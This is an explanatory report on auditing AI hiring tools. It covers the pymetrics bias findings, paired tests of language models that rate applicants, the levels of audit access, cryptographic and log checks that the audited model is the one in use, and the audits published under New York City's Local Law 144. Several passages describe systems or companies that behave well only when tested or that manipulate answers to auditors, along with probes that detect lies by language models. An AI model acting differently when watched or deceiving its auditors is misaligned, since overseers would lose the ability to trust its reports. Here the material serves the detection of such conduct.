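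Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for jobs in finance. Its results can look balanced when pooled across employers, but that doesn't help a black applicant who wants to work in finance. Pooling across employers also departs from the US guidelines, which were written for a single employer, although New York City's guidance appears to allow it.

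Averaging the ratios within broad occupations still hid disparities. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematics, the average for black applicants was 0.81, although 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction.

Pooling can also make a vendor look worse than it is. If the vendor had treated X and Y equally in both jobs, but X had applied mainly for the more selective one, the pooled results would show a disparity that existed in neither job. Testing each position separately avoids both errors but leaves smaller samples. The researchers could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on black applicants, so the 10.6% covers only the positions with enough data and may not hold for the rest.

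### How far the racial findings reach

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The company had told the 2021 auditors that over 75% of players answered its demographic survey, but employers could prevent it from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, since some of the people with no recorded race must also have applied to the affected positions. This is convincing for the number of people affected, but less so for the impact ratios, which could be too high or too low if the people who stated their race played differently from those who did not. An internal pymetrics study, which Wilson and colleagues saw, compared the company's records with those of four clients and found similar patterns of disclosure across demographic groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

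The data also stop at the recommendation, so they don't show who got an interview or a job. Nor do they show how the same employers would have chosen without the tool. In their summary for Stanford HAI, the researchers write that such tools "increase racial bias", which is a stronger claim than the data support. It is unclear whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

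The results also don't describe the product as it is today. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, shortly before the data end, and General names Harver as the current owner. The data agreement allowed the company to have the publication describe any attempts to fix the problems. The paper describes no such attempts and contains no reply to the findings from pymetrics or Harver.

### Rejection by every employer

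An applicant rejected by one employer may be judged differently by another, but this is less likely if both use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, so someone who applied to two companies sharing a model could receive the same score at both. This rarely happened. More often, different models scored the same stored game results similarly.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared the share of people rejected everywhere with the share they would expect if each decision were independent. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the expected chance is:

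chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If each of four positions had a 42% rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected from all four. In the real data, 10% of people who applied to four positions, or roughly 3,600, got no recommendation. The researchers calculated their baseline for independent decisions from each position's actual selection rate, and the observed share exceeded that baseline for every number of applications they examined. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20, got no recommendation.

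Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' dependence on one vendor. They compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and co-authors sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere closely matched the independent baseline. But Kline and co-authors had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates whom every employer would turn down. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers with entirely separate hiring methods would still reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor.

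The researchers also asked whether the people rejected everywhere had just applied for the wrong jobs. The company ran the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them. Few people can apply for hundreds of jobs, so the researchers limited each applicant to models that had assessed some of the same people as the models they had actually faced. An applicant would then have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have put the applicant in the pool that a recruiter considered.

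## How much must an auditor see, and can the answers be trusted?

Bommasani and colleagues could test each position separately because pymetrics had agreed to share its records. Few companies agree to this, so an outsider usually has to start with whatever she can collect without their help.

### Auditing without permission

In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an internet platform:

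| Design | What the auditor does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | Does not disturb the system | Needs the company or a law to release the code, which may not show how the program treats people |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects it from their browsers with their permission | Does not disturb the system | Unreliable memories, unrepresentative volunteers and no experimental control |
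| Scraping audit | Sends automated queries and records the results | Works well for information that is already public | Often breaks terms of service, and cannot easily show what caused a result |
| Sock puppet audit | Uses programs that pose as users who differ in one trait | Gives close control, even over sensitive traits such as HIV status | Feeds false data into the system |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Gives similar control with genuine human users | Costs money, unless the testers volunteer |

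US law was once a strong reason to avoid scraping and sock puppets. Both often broke websites' terms of service, which might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. One of Sandvig and colleagues had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They therefore favoured recruited testers, since someone paid to type in a search is still a genuine user. They thought it absurd that the law might forbid a program to do what it allowed a paid tester to do.

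Sandvig, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove were among the plaintiffs who won the 2020 federal court ruling in favour of research into online discrimination, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules ‘Big Data’ Discrimination Studies Do Not Violate Federal Anti-Hacking Law*. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in another case in 2021. The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* concludes that breaking terms of service alone does not create liability under the act.

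Companies can still sue for breach of contract. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a website's owner generally has to prove a valid agreement, a breach and resulting harm. In one case, a court found that a non-profit had not harmed a platform by scraping public information for advocacy. The risk is greater for pages behind a password. Recruited users may also breach terms they have accepted if they install a browser extension that collects data for researchers. Collecting data through recruited users is therefore no longer clearly safer than scraping public pages.

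Auditors who use sock puppets also risk breaking laws against fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a plan to test websites' age checks with simple disguises and various identity cards. The researchers designed the study to comply with the hacking law, but then found that anti-fraud laws were the obstacle. Invented job applicants raise a similar problem, because the auditor gives a company false information about who is applying. Researchers have little guidance on when such deception is legal.

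Invented applications also waste the time of people who have done nothing wrong. Sandvig and colleagues accept this if the question is important enough, but they warn against using the method lightly. In 2001 a Columbia University professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen of them sued.

The last four designs suit websites that anyone can use, such as the one where applicants played the pymetrics games. A journalist cannot send invented defendants to a court or invented patients to a hospital, so outsiders who study the systems used there need records of real cases.

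### How many applications a paired test needs

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, usually the name. The number of applications she needs depends on the size of the gap she wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, a standard formula gives the number for each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

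The 1.96 is the usual value for the 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. The term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24, or 0.49, and the squared gap is 0.01. The auditor therefore needs 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 applications from each sex. If the tool selected 45% of women, she would need about 1,560 from each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

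The formula does not account for the pairing of men and women, so it can overstate how many pairs a paired test needs. If the tool gives both members of a pair the same answer, that pair shows no difference in treatment. If the tool treats 86% of pairs alike and favours the man in 12% and the woman in 2%, the gap is still 10 percentage points, but about 110 pairs are enough to detect it. An auditor who does not know beforehand how often the answers will differ can cautiously plan for 385 pairs.

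The 770 invented applications, all sent to one employer, would equal almost a third of the 2,404 that an average pymetrics position received. They might arouse suspicion or take shortlist places from real people. An auditor who can run the software herself avoids both problems.

### Language models that rate applicants

Anyone can pay to query the large language models behind many new hiring tools, so researchers can test these models without asking an employer. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They used the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants, so they built a simple screening tool. It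 gave a language model the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

The researchers first compared the ratings that one model, GPT-3.5, gave the real applicants. The result depended on which ratings counted as success. If only a 5 counted, the model favoured black and Hispanic applicants over white ones. If a 4 also counted, it favoured white applicants, and if a 3 counted too, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise and could not show whether a gap came from the model or from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

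To separate these explanations, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, for a total of 6,408. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. They took the names from North Carolina's voter file, choosing those most strongly associated with each group. When they asked the models to identify an applicant's race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

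Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applications. They generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. In further tests of GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview or told the model to follow US guidance on discrimination. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the cause may be the later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases.

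A paired test can also miss discrimination. A tool that deleted every name would treat both members of a pair alike, but it might still penalise a dialect or a type of job associated with one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text.

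Other studies have found different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 paired job postings each. It found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer models, and only one model favoured names associated with white people. Vohra and Ravikiran tested decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' demographic group did. An employer therefore learns little from an audit of the underlying model unless the auditor used the employer's own instructions and scoring method.

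### Tools assembled from several suppliers

Employers often use a language model as one part of a larger tool. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and laws on hiring systems whose parts come from different companies. One supplier may extract facts from résumés, another may rank the applicants, and the employer may set the cutoff.

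Components that seem harmless alone can discriminate when combined. Suppose a program that reads résumés leaves the "degree" field empty when it doesn't recognise a foreign university. This does little harm if a recruiter also reads the résumé. But another company's ranking program may treat the empty field as no degree, and the employer may have set a cutoff that nobody without a degree can reach. Each supplier could test its own product and find nothing wrong.

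Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the others cooperate. This is convincing if the auditor has to explain a disparity, but the employer could detect one by sending paired applications through the assembled tool and comparing only the final results. The test would show that the tool treated two groups differently, but not which company should fix it. The result would also be outdated once any supplier changed its component.

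### When nobody recorded race or sex

In a paired test, the auditor chooses the race and sex of each invented applicant. To compare outcomes for real people, she has to find out which groups they belong to. Most applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and missing data also weaken many of the bias audits published in New York City. An auditor can ask people for their group, infer it from other information, or calculate how much the missing answers could change the result.

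Asking is the most direct method, but people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an employer selected 40 of 100 women and rejected the other 60. If all the successful women answer a survey afterwards but only half the rejected ones do, the selection rate among respondents is 40 of 70, or 57%, instead of the true 40%. Collecting the information before the decision avoids this error, but some applicants will still decline to answer, perhaps because they fear discrimination.

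When people haven't reported their race or sex, auditors can guess it from other information. The Texas school district had no self-reported race or sex for its applicants, so Gaebler and colleagues judged both from the interview videos before calculating impact ratios. Auditors without videos can use names and addresses. Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are black and half are white, and that black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining such evidence, gives odds of three to one, or a 75% probability, that the applicant is black. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

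Wrong guesses mix the groups, which usually makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor misclassifies a random quarter of each group as belonging to the other, the apparent rates become 55% and 45%. The ratio rises to 0.82, and the tool seems to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

But the errors may not be random. Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods are more likely to be misclassified as white. If they also have higher incomes and a lender approves more of them, the people still classified as black will have a lower approval rate than black applicants as a whole, and the disparity may look larger than it is.

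The third method, bounding, avoids guessing by calculating the most extreme results that the missing answers allow. Suppose that 400 applicants have stated their group and 100 have not, and that the tool selected 50 of those 100:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stated their group | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.83 for Y |
| If all 50 selected people with no stated group belong to X, and all 50 rejected ones to Y | 170 of 250 (68%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0.59 for Y |
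| If all 50 selected people with no stated group belong to Y, and all 50 rejected ones to X | 120 of 250 (48%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 0.80 for X |

The truth must lie between the last two rows, but this range is too wide to show which group fared worse, even though only a fifth of the answers are missing in this example. With 60% missing, as at pymetrics, the range would usually be useless. An auditor could narrow it by persuading a random sample of the people who had not answered to respond.

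### The dispute over access

An auditor who has the company's cooperation still has to agree with it on what she may examine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example from a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs she chooses | Whether the model recommends an invented applicant |
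| Grey-box | Some internal information | Some of the intermediate calculations behind a recommendation |
| White-box | The whole model, including the numbers it learned in training | How each game measurement affects the score |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal tests and details of use | Which employees the vendor used as positive examples |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. When the auditor finds a fault, the outputs give little indication of its cause, and explanations of a decision based on outputs alone are often misleading.

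With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the result most, instead of finding them by trial and error. Outside-the-box access can show her where a problem started. If she learns that a company trained its system on judgements by an unrepresentative group, for example, she knows which biases to look for. A report on the company's own tests lets her concentrate on what the company did not test.

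Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. An auditor who submits an application and sees the system reject it has direct evidence of what the system does, while code and training data provide less conclusive evidence. The same test can work on many systems and remain usable after a company changes its model. It is also relatively cheap, can take place before launch, and doesn't require the company to reveal its algorithm or data.

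The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They object to routinely demanding access to the entire development process. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns image models and large language models, where auditors often look for rare inputs that cause strange failures. Measuring the selection rates of ordinary applicants is easier.

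Some of the best-known audits of decision systems used even less than black-box access. The studies of COMPAS and the hospital algorithm relied on records of real people, which were more useful than access to the model's internals would have been.

Companies resist deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Both concerns are real, and black-box access does not remove them entirely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that people have used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model and to extract some of its training data.

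Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A company could keep the model on its own computers and let the auditor run tests there without copying it. The auditor could develop tests on a mock version with invented data, then submit them to run on the real model. For more sensitive work, the auditor could visit a secure room at the company, as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and rules against conflicts of interest already protect the clients of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

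### An experiment with small classifiers

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model improves an audit, and whether more queries or computing could make up for limited access. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing it could use. The auditor was a second neural network, called a probe, which learned to carry out the audit from the information available to it.

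For the fairness test, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on randomly generated data. Each classifier had five inputs, one of which showed which of two groups a case belonged to. They trained some classifiers to treat the groups similarly and others to treat them differently. The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups, which the researchers call the fairness gap. It learned from 1,155 classifiers whose gaps were known, and they tested it on 253 others.

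At the lowest level of access, the probe received only each classifier's yes-or-no predictions. The next level added the raw score behind each prediction. Further levels added the outputs of the classifier's three internal layers of calculation, starting with the layer nearest the final output. The number of queries ranged from 4 to 100, and the probe's size ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

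Deeper access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so more queries reduce the error due to chance, which deeper access does little to reduce. With 50 queries from each group and selection rates near 50%, chance typically shifts the difference by about 10 percentage points.

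The researchers also tested whether the probe could detect manipulated answers. They trained another 1,500 classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one in the query. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

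A probe given only the predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Detection was therefore possible only with access to more than the predictions, and it was still unreliable, since these gains bring the average to only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped.

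Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor and a company can sometimes bargain over access. A company that won't reveal a model's internal workings might offer more queries or computing power instead. This could be a good trade for an auditor who needs a simple fairness estimate, but a bad one if she has reason to distrust the answers.

The experiment is weak evidence of how much access a real audit needs. The classifiers were tiny, their data were artificial, and the probe could learn from more than a thousand similar models with known answers, a collection no real auditor of a lender has. The researchers tested only one kind of manipulation, and the simulated developer did not invent false internal values to match a false answer. They also did not vary access to documents or training data, so the results do not contradict Casper and colleagues' argument that such material is valuable.

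Results from one task may not carry over to another. A third test used probes to detect lies by four large language models. Access to the internal layer nearest the output provided most of the benefit, and layers farther from the output added little. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds.

### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

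An auditee may show an auditor a different system from the one it deploys. This can happen without intending to deceive, for example if a vendor provides last month's model or the employer uses a different cutoff from the one in the test. A dishonest company could also behave well only when it knew someone was testing it. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions in official tests but not in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

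**Comparison with public behaviour.** An auditor of software can do something similar. She collects decisions that real people have received, submits the same information to the model the company has given her, and checks whether the answers match. If the two systems disagree on a share d of cases, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no disagreement is:

chance of missing the difference = (1 − d)ⁿ

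If 5% of decisions are mismatches, an auditor needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% are, she needs to check 299. She should get the decisions from the people affected or choose them herself from complete records, because a company could otherwise select cases that match. If she suspects that the mismatches affect one group, she needs a large enough sample from that group.

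The main difficulty is finding people who will share their data. The auditor also needs the exact information that the system used at the time, and the method works best when the same input always gives the same answer, as with the pymetrics models. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the auditor would have to compare patterns over many answers. A hospital or welfare office may never tell people their scores, in which case the auditor depends on the organisation's own records.

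A log is an automatic record of what a system did. For a hiring tool, a useful entry would contain the applicant's data, the version of the model, the score, the cutoff and the final decision. An auditor could then recalculate old scores and see when the system changed.

Developers do not always keep the records an auditor would want. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for issues such as privacy or fairness. Of 5,733 uses of specialised tools for these purposes, only 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness. It found that developers did not routinely log measures of fairness.

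Practice at employers and welfare offices may be better or worse, because these projects are not a sample of the systems they use. The absence of fairness measures is less serious if the log contains every decision and the group of the person affected, because an auditor can then calculate the measures herself. Keeping such detailed records takes storage space and creates a privacy risk.

The greater weakness of logs is that the auditee controls them and could omit or change entries. One remedy is to regularly give an outsider a digital fingerprint of the log, which is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. Any later change to the file would almost certainly produce a different string. Comparing fingerprints can therefore reveal later changes, but it can't show whether the original entries were true or complete.

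**Cryptographic proofs.** The most ambitious proposals would let outsiders verify a model without seeing it. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model designed to reveal nothing about its contents. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could then establish that the committed model meets a fairness criterion. Later, the company could attach a proof to each decision showing that the same model produced it.

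*FairProof* (2024) aims to guarantee that a company uses the same model for every prediction. It also gives the person concerned a certificate of how fair the model is for someone with their data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) offers a slightly weaker guarantee, that the company uses the certified model for the vast majority of queries.

Such proofs take much more computing than running the model normally. *FairZK* (2025) produced a proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saved time by using the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, without running the model on a dataset. That is little time for an annual audit of a model that size, but the largest language model in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues has 72 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many. The 343 seconds also cover only the proof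 that the model is fair. Proving that the model made each later decision would take additional work, and somebody would have to check those proofs.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a study of cryptographic certificates, emphasises that a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. A proof cannot show that the criterion was sensible, that an applicant's data were accurate or that a recruiter followed the recommendation. In principle, pymetrics could have proved that its pooled impact ratio for black applicants was 0.90 without revealing any of its models. That proof would have been correct but would have hidden the same 82 positions.

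When an auditor already has white-box access, the company no longer needs to hide the model from her, so a simpler check may be enough. She can take a fingerprint of the model she tested, then visit without warning and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's live system. The company can also add the fingerprint to every entry in its log. She still has to trust that the computer she inspects is the one making the decisions, so she has good reason to also compare a random sample of real decisions with the tested model's outputs.

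## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires none of these checks. An employer can comply by publishing a yearly table of selection rates and impact ratios and notifying applicants that it uses the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Since it took effect in July 2023, researchers have been able to study how employers, auditors and a regulator behave when audits are legally required.

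### Which tools the law covers

The city enacted the law in late 2021 and left the details to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which held two rounds of public comment and postponed the start twice. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes such a tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

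In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter reads before every decision would probably count as substantial assistance. The department's rules are narrower. They cover a tool only if the employer does at least one of these things with its output:

1. relies on it alone;
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion;
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

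Suppose two employers buy the same game-based test. The first gives the test 40% of the weight and the résumé and interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally and doesn't need one, although an applicant could be rejected for a poor score at either company. Wright and colleagues point out that each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An applicant can't see the weights and has no formal way under the law to challenge the employer's decision.

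They also found no vendor that appeared to sell a tool that completely replaces human judgement, so in practice the law's reach depends on the meaning of "substantially assist". Industry lobbying helped shape that definition, according to the analysis of public comments in *Auditing Work*, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Auditing the Audits*. Lobbying also contributed to the law's omission of disability, pregnancy and age.

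### What an employer has to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The audit must report results by race, by sex and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, she reports each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the sample's median. She then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. She must also state how many people she left out because their race or sex was unknown.

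The figures normally come from data on real applicants, which the rules call "historical data". An auditor can combine data from several employers, and can use other data ("test data") if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

The employer must publish a "clear and conspicuous" summary of the audit results on the employment section of its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires this notice to name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, and to let candidates request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. If a candidate asks in writing, the employer has 30 days to tell them the type and source of the data and how long it keeps the data.

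An employer can refuse a request for an alternative to the software unless another law requires it to agree, for instance because of a disability. DLA Piper overstates this protection by calling it a right to "opt out", since someone who objects to the software may have to give up the job.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. They calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days.

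Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool once it publishes the figure. The employer could still be breaking other discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce. The idea behind the law is that applicants will use the published results to avoid unfair tools, and that employers and vendors will improve the tools in response. This works only if applicants can find the results, understand them and apply elsewhere.

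### Few employers published anything

In an early search, with help from tips by lawyers and auditors, the *Cybersecurity Law Report* found public audit results from only five companies (Fleischer-Black, *NYC AI Audit Law*).

Wright and colleagues organised a much larger search, in which 155 students acted as job seekers and looked through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Employers had put these documents in different parts of their websites, which made them hard for job seekers to find.

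The researchers did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, put a report where the students did not find it, or sent their notices by email, which the law allows. But some may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and then hidden the result.

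The public cannot tell whether these employers' missing documents mean a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can't count the employers that have failed to show they comply, because they don't know which ones the law covers. They can count only those that have shown it.

Employers have a financial reason to keep the public uninformed. A published table with a low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and such a case can cost far more than the maximum fine. An employer with an embarrassing result could also give the tool less weight in hiring decisions and decide that the tool no longer needs an audit. Nearly all the published reports showed ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may partly explain this. If so, the published results make hiring tools look fairer than they are, though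 nobody outside the companies has seen enough unpublished audits to know by how much.

The auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had trouble getting data from vendors and employers. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a company could pick the most flattering data, or follow the law's wording while defeating its purpose. The published audits contain several choices that could have this effect.

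### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. A team of six spent hundreds of hours on the work and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Two of the six work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has put its data and code online for others to check.

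The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The researchers contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applications. The gap is partly misleading, because much of that software may not score or select anyone and many of the companies may not hire in New York.

About half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in their reports were above 0.8. Their 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, so the remaining 4% amounts to about 15 low ratios, an average of slightly more than one per report.

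All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The rest showed few clear trends, which would be expected if some of the low ratios were due to chance in small groups.

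A ratio above 1 also appeared in 54% of the audits. This is impossible if an auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but a reader often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue tools with many identical numbers. They think the reports probably relied on the same analyses, and call such cases "silent duplicates". The rules allow employers to share an audit, so the companies may have done nothing wrong. But a job seeker comparing two of these employers would learn little about how each treats its applicants. Pooling data can also hide a disparity in a single position, as it did at pymetrics.

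Another 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for fake applicants. Random scores put roughly half of every large group above the median, so they produce impact ratios close to 1 however unfair the tool is. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

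The scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median, may not reflect how employers use a tool, because few of them interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and that 500 of each score above the median. The audit reports a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 140 men and 60 women, it selects 14% of the men and 6% of the women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43.

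Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. The researchers found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. Some employers and auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the tool was first used, although the law requires employers to disclose it.

Some companies made broad claims based on these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm reported that a tool had failed.

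### What missing answers could hide

Most audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several lacked this data for far more people than they included in their impact ratios. The law requires auditors to leave these people out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and that another 60 applicants, 15 of them selected, did not state their sex. The published impact ratio will be 0.90, but the true ratio depends on who the 60 people are:

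| Assumption about the 60 people | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a bias audit | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 for women |
| All are women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 160 (37.5%) | 0.75 for women |
| All are men | 65 of 160 (40.6%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 for men |
| The 15 selected are men and the 45 rejected are women | 65 of 115 (56.5%) | 45 of 145 (31%) | 0.55 for women |

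The tool meets the four-fifths rule under two of these assumptions and breaks it under the other two. The last row is an extreme case, but the published figures don't rule it out.

Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. They had less to work with, because a report does not have to say how many of the people with unknown race or sex the tool selected. For each group, they therefore assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, and calculated the rates that would result if the tool had rejected or selected every one of them:

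lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Here "selected" and "applicants" count only people known to belong to the group. In the example, the women's rate could be between 45 ÷ 160, or 28%, and 105 ÷ 160, or 66%. Dividing by the men's known rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.56 and 1.31. If we knew that the tool selected 15 of the 60, the ratio would be exactly 0.75, as long as all 60 were women.

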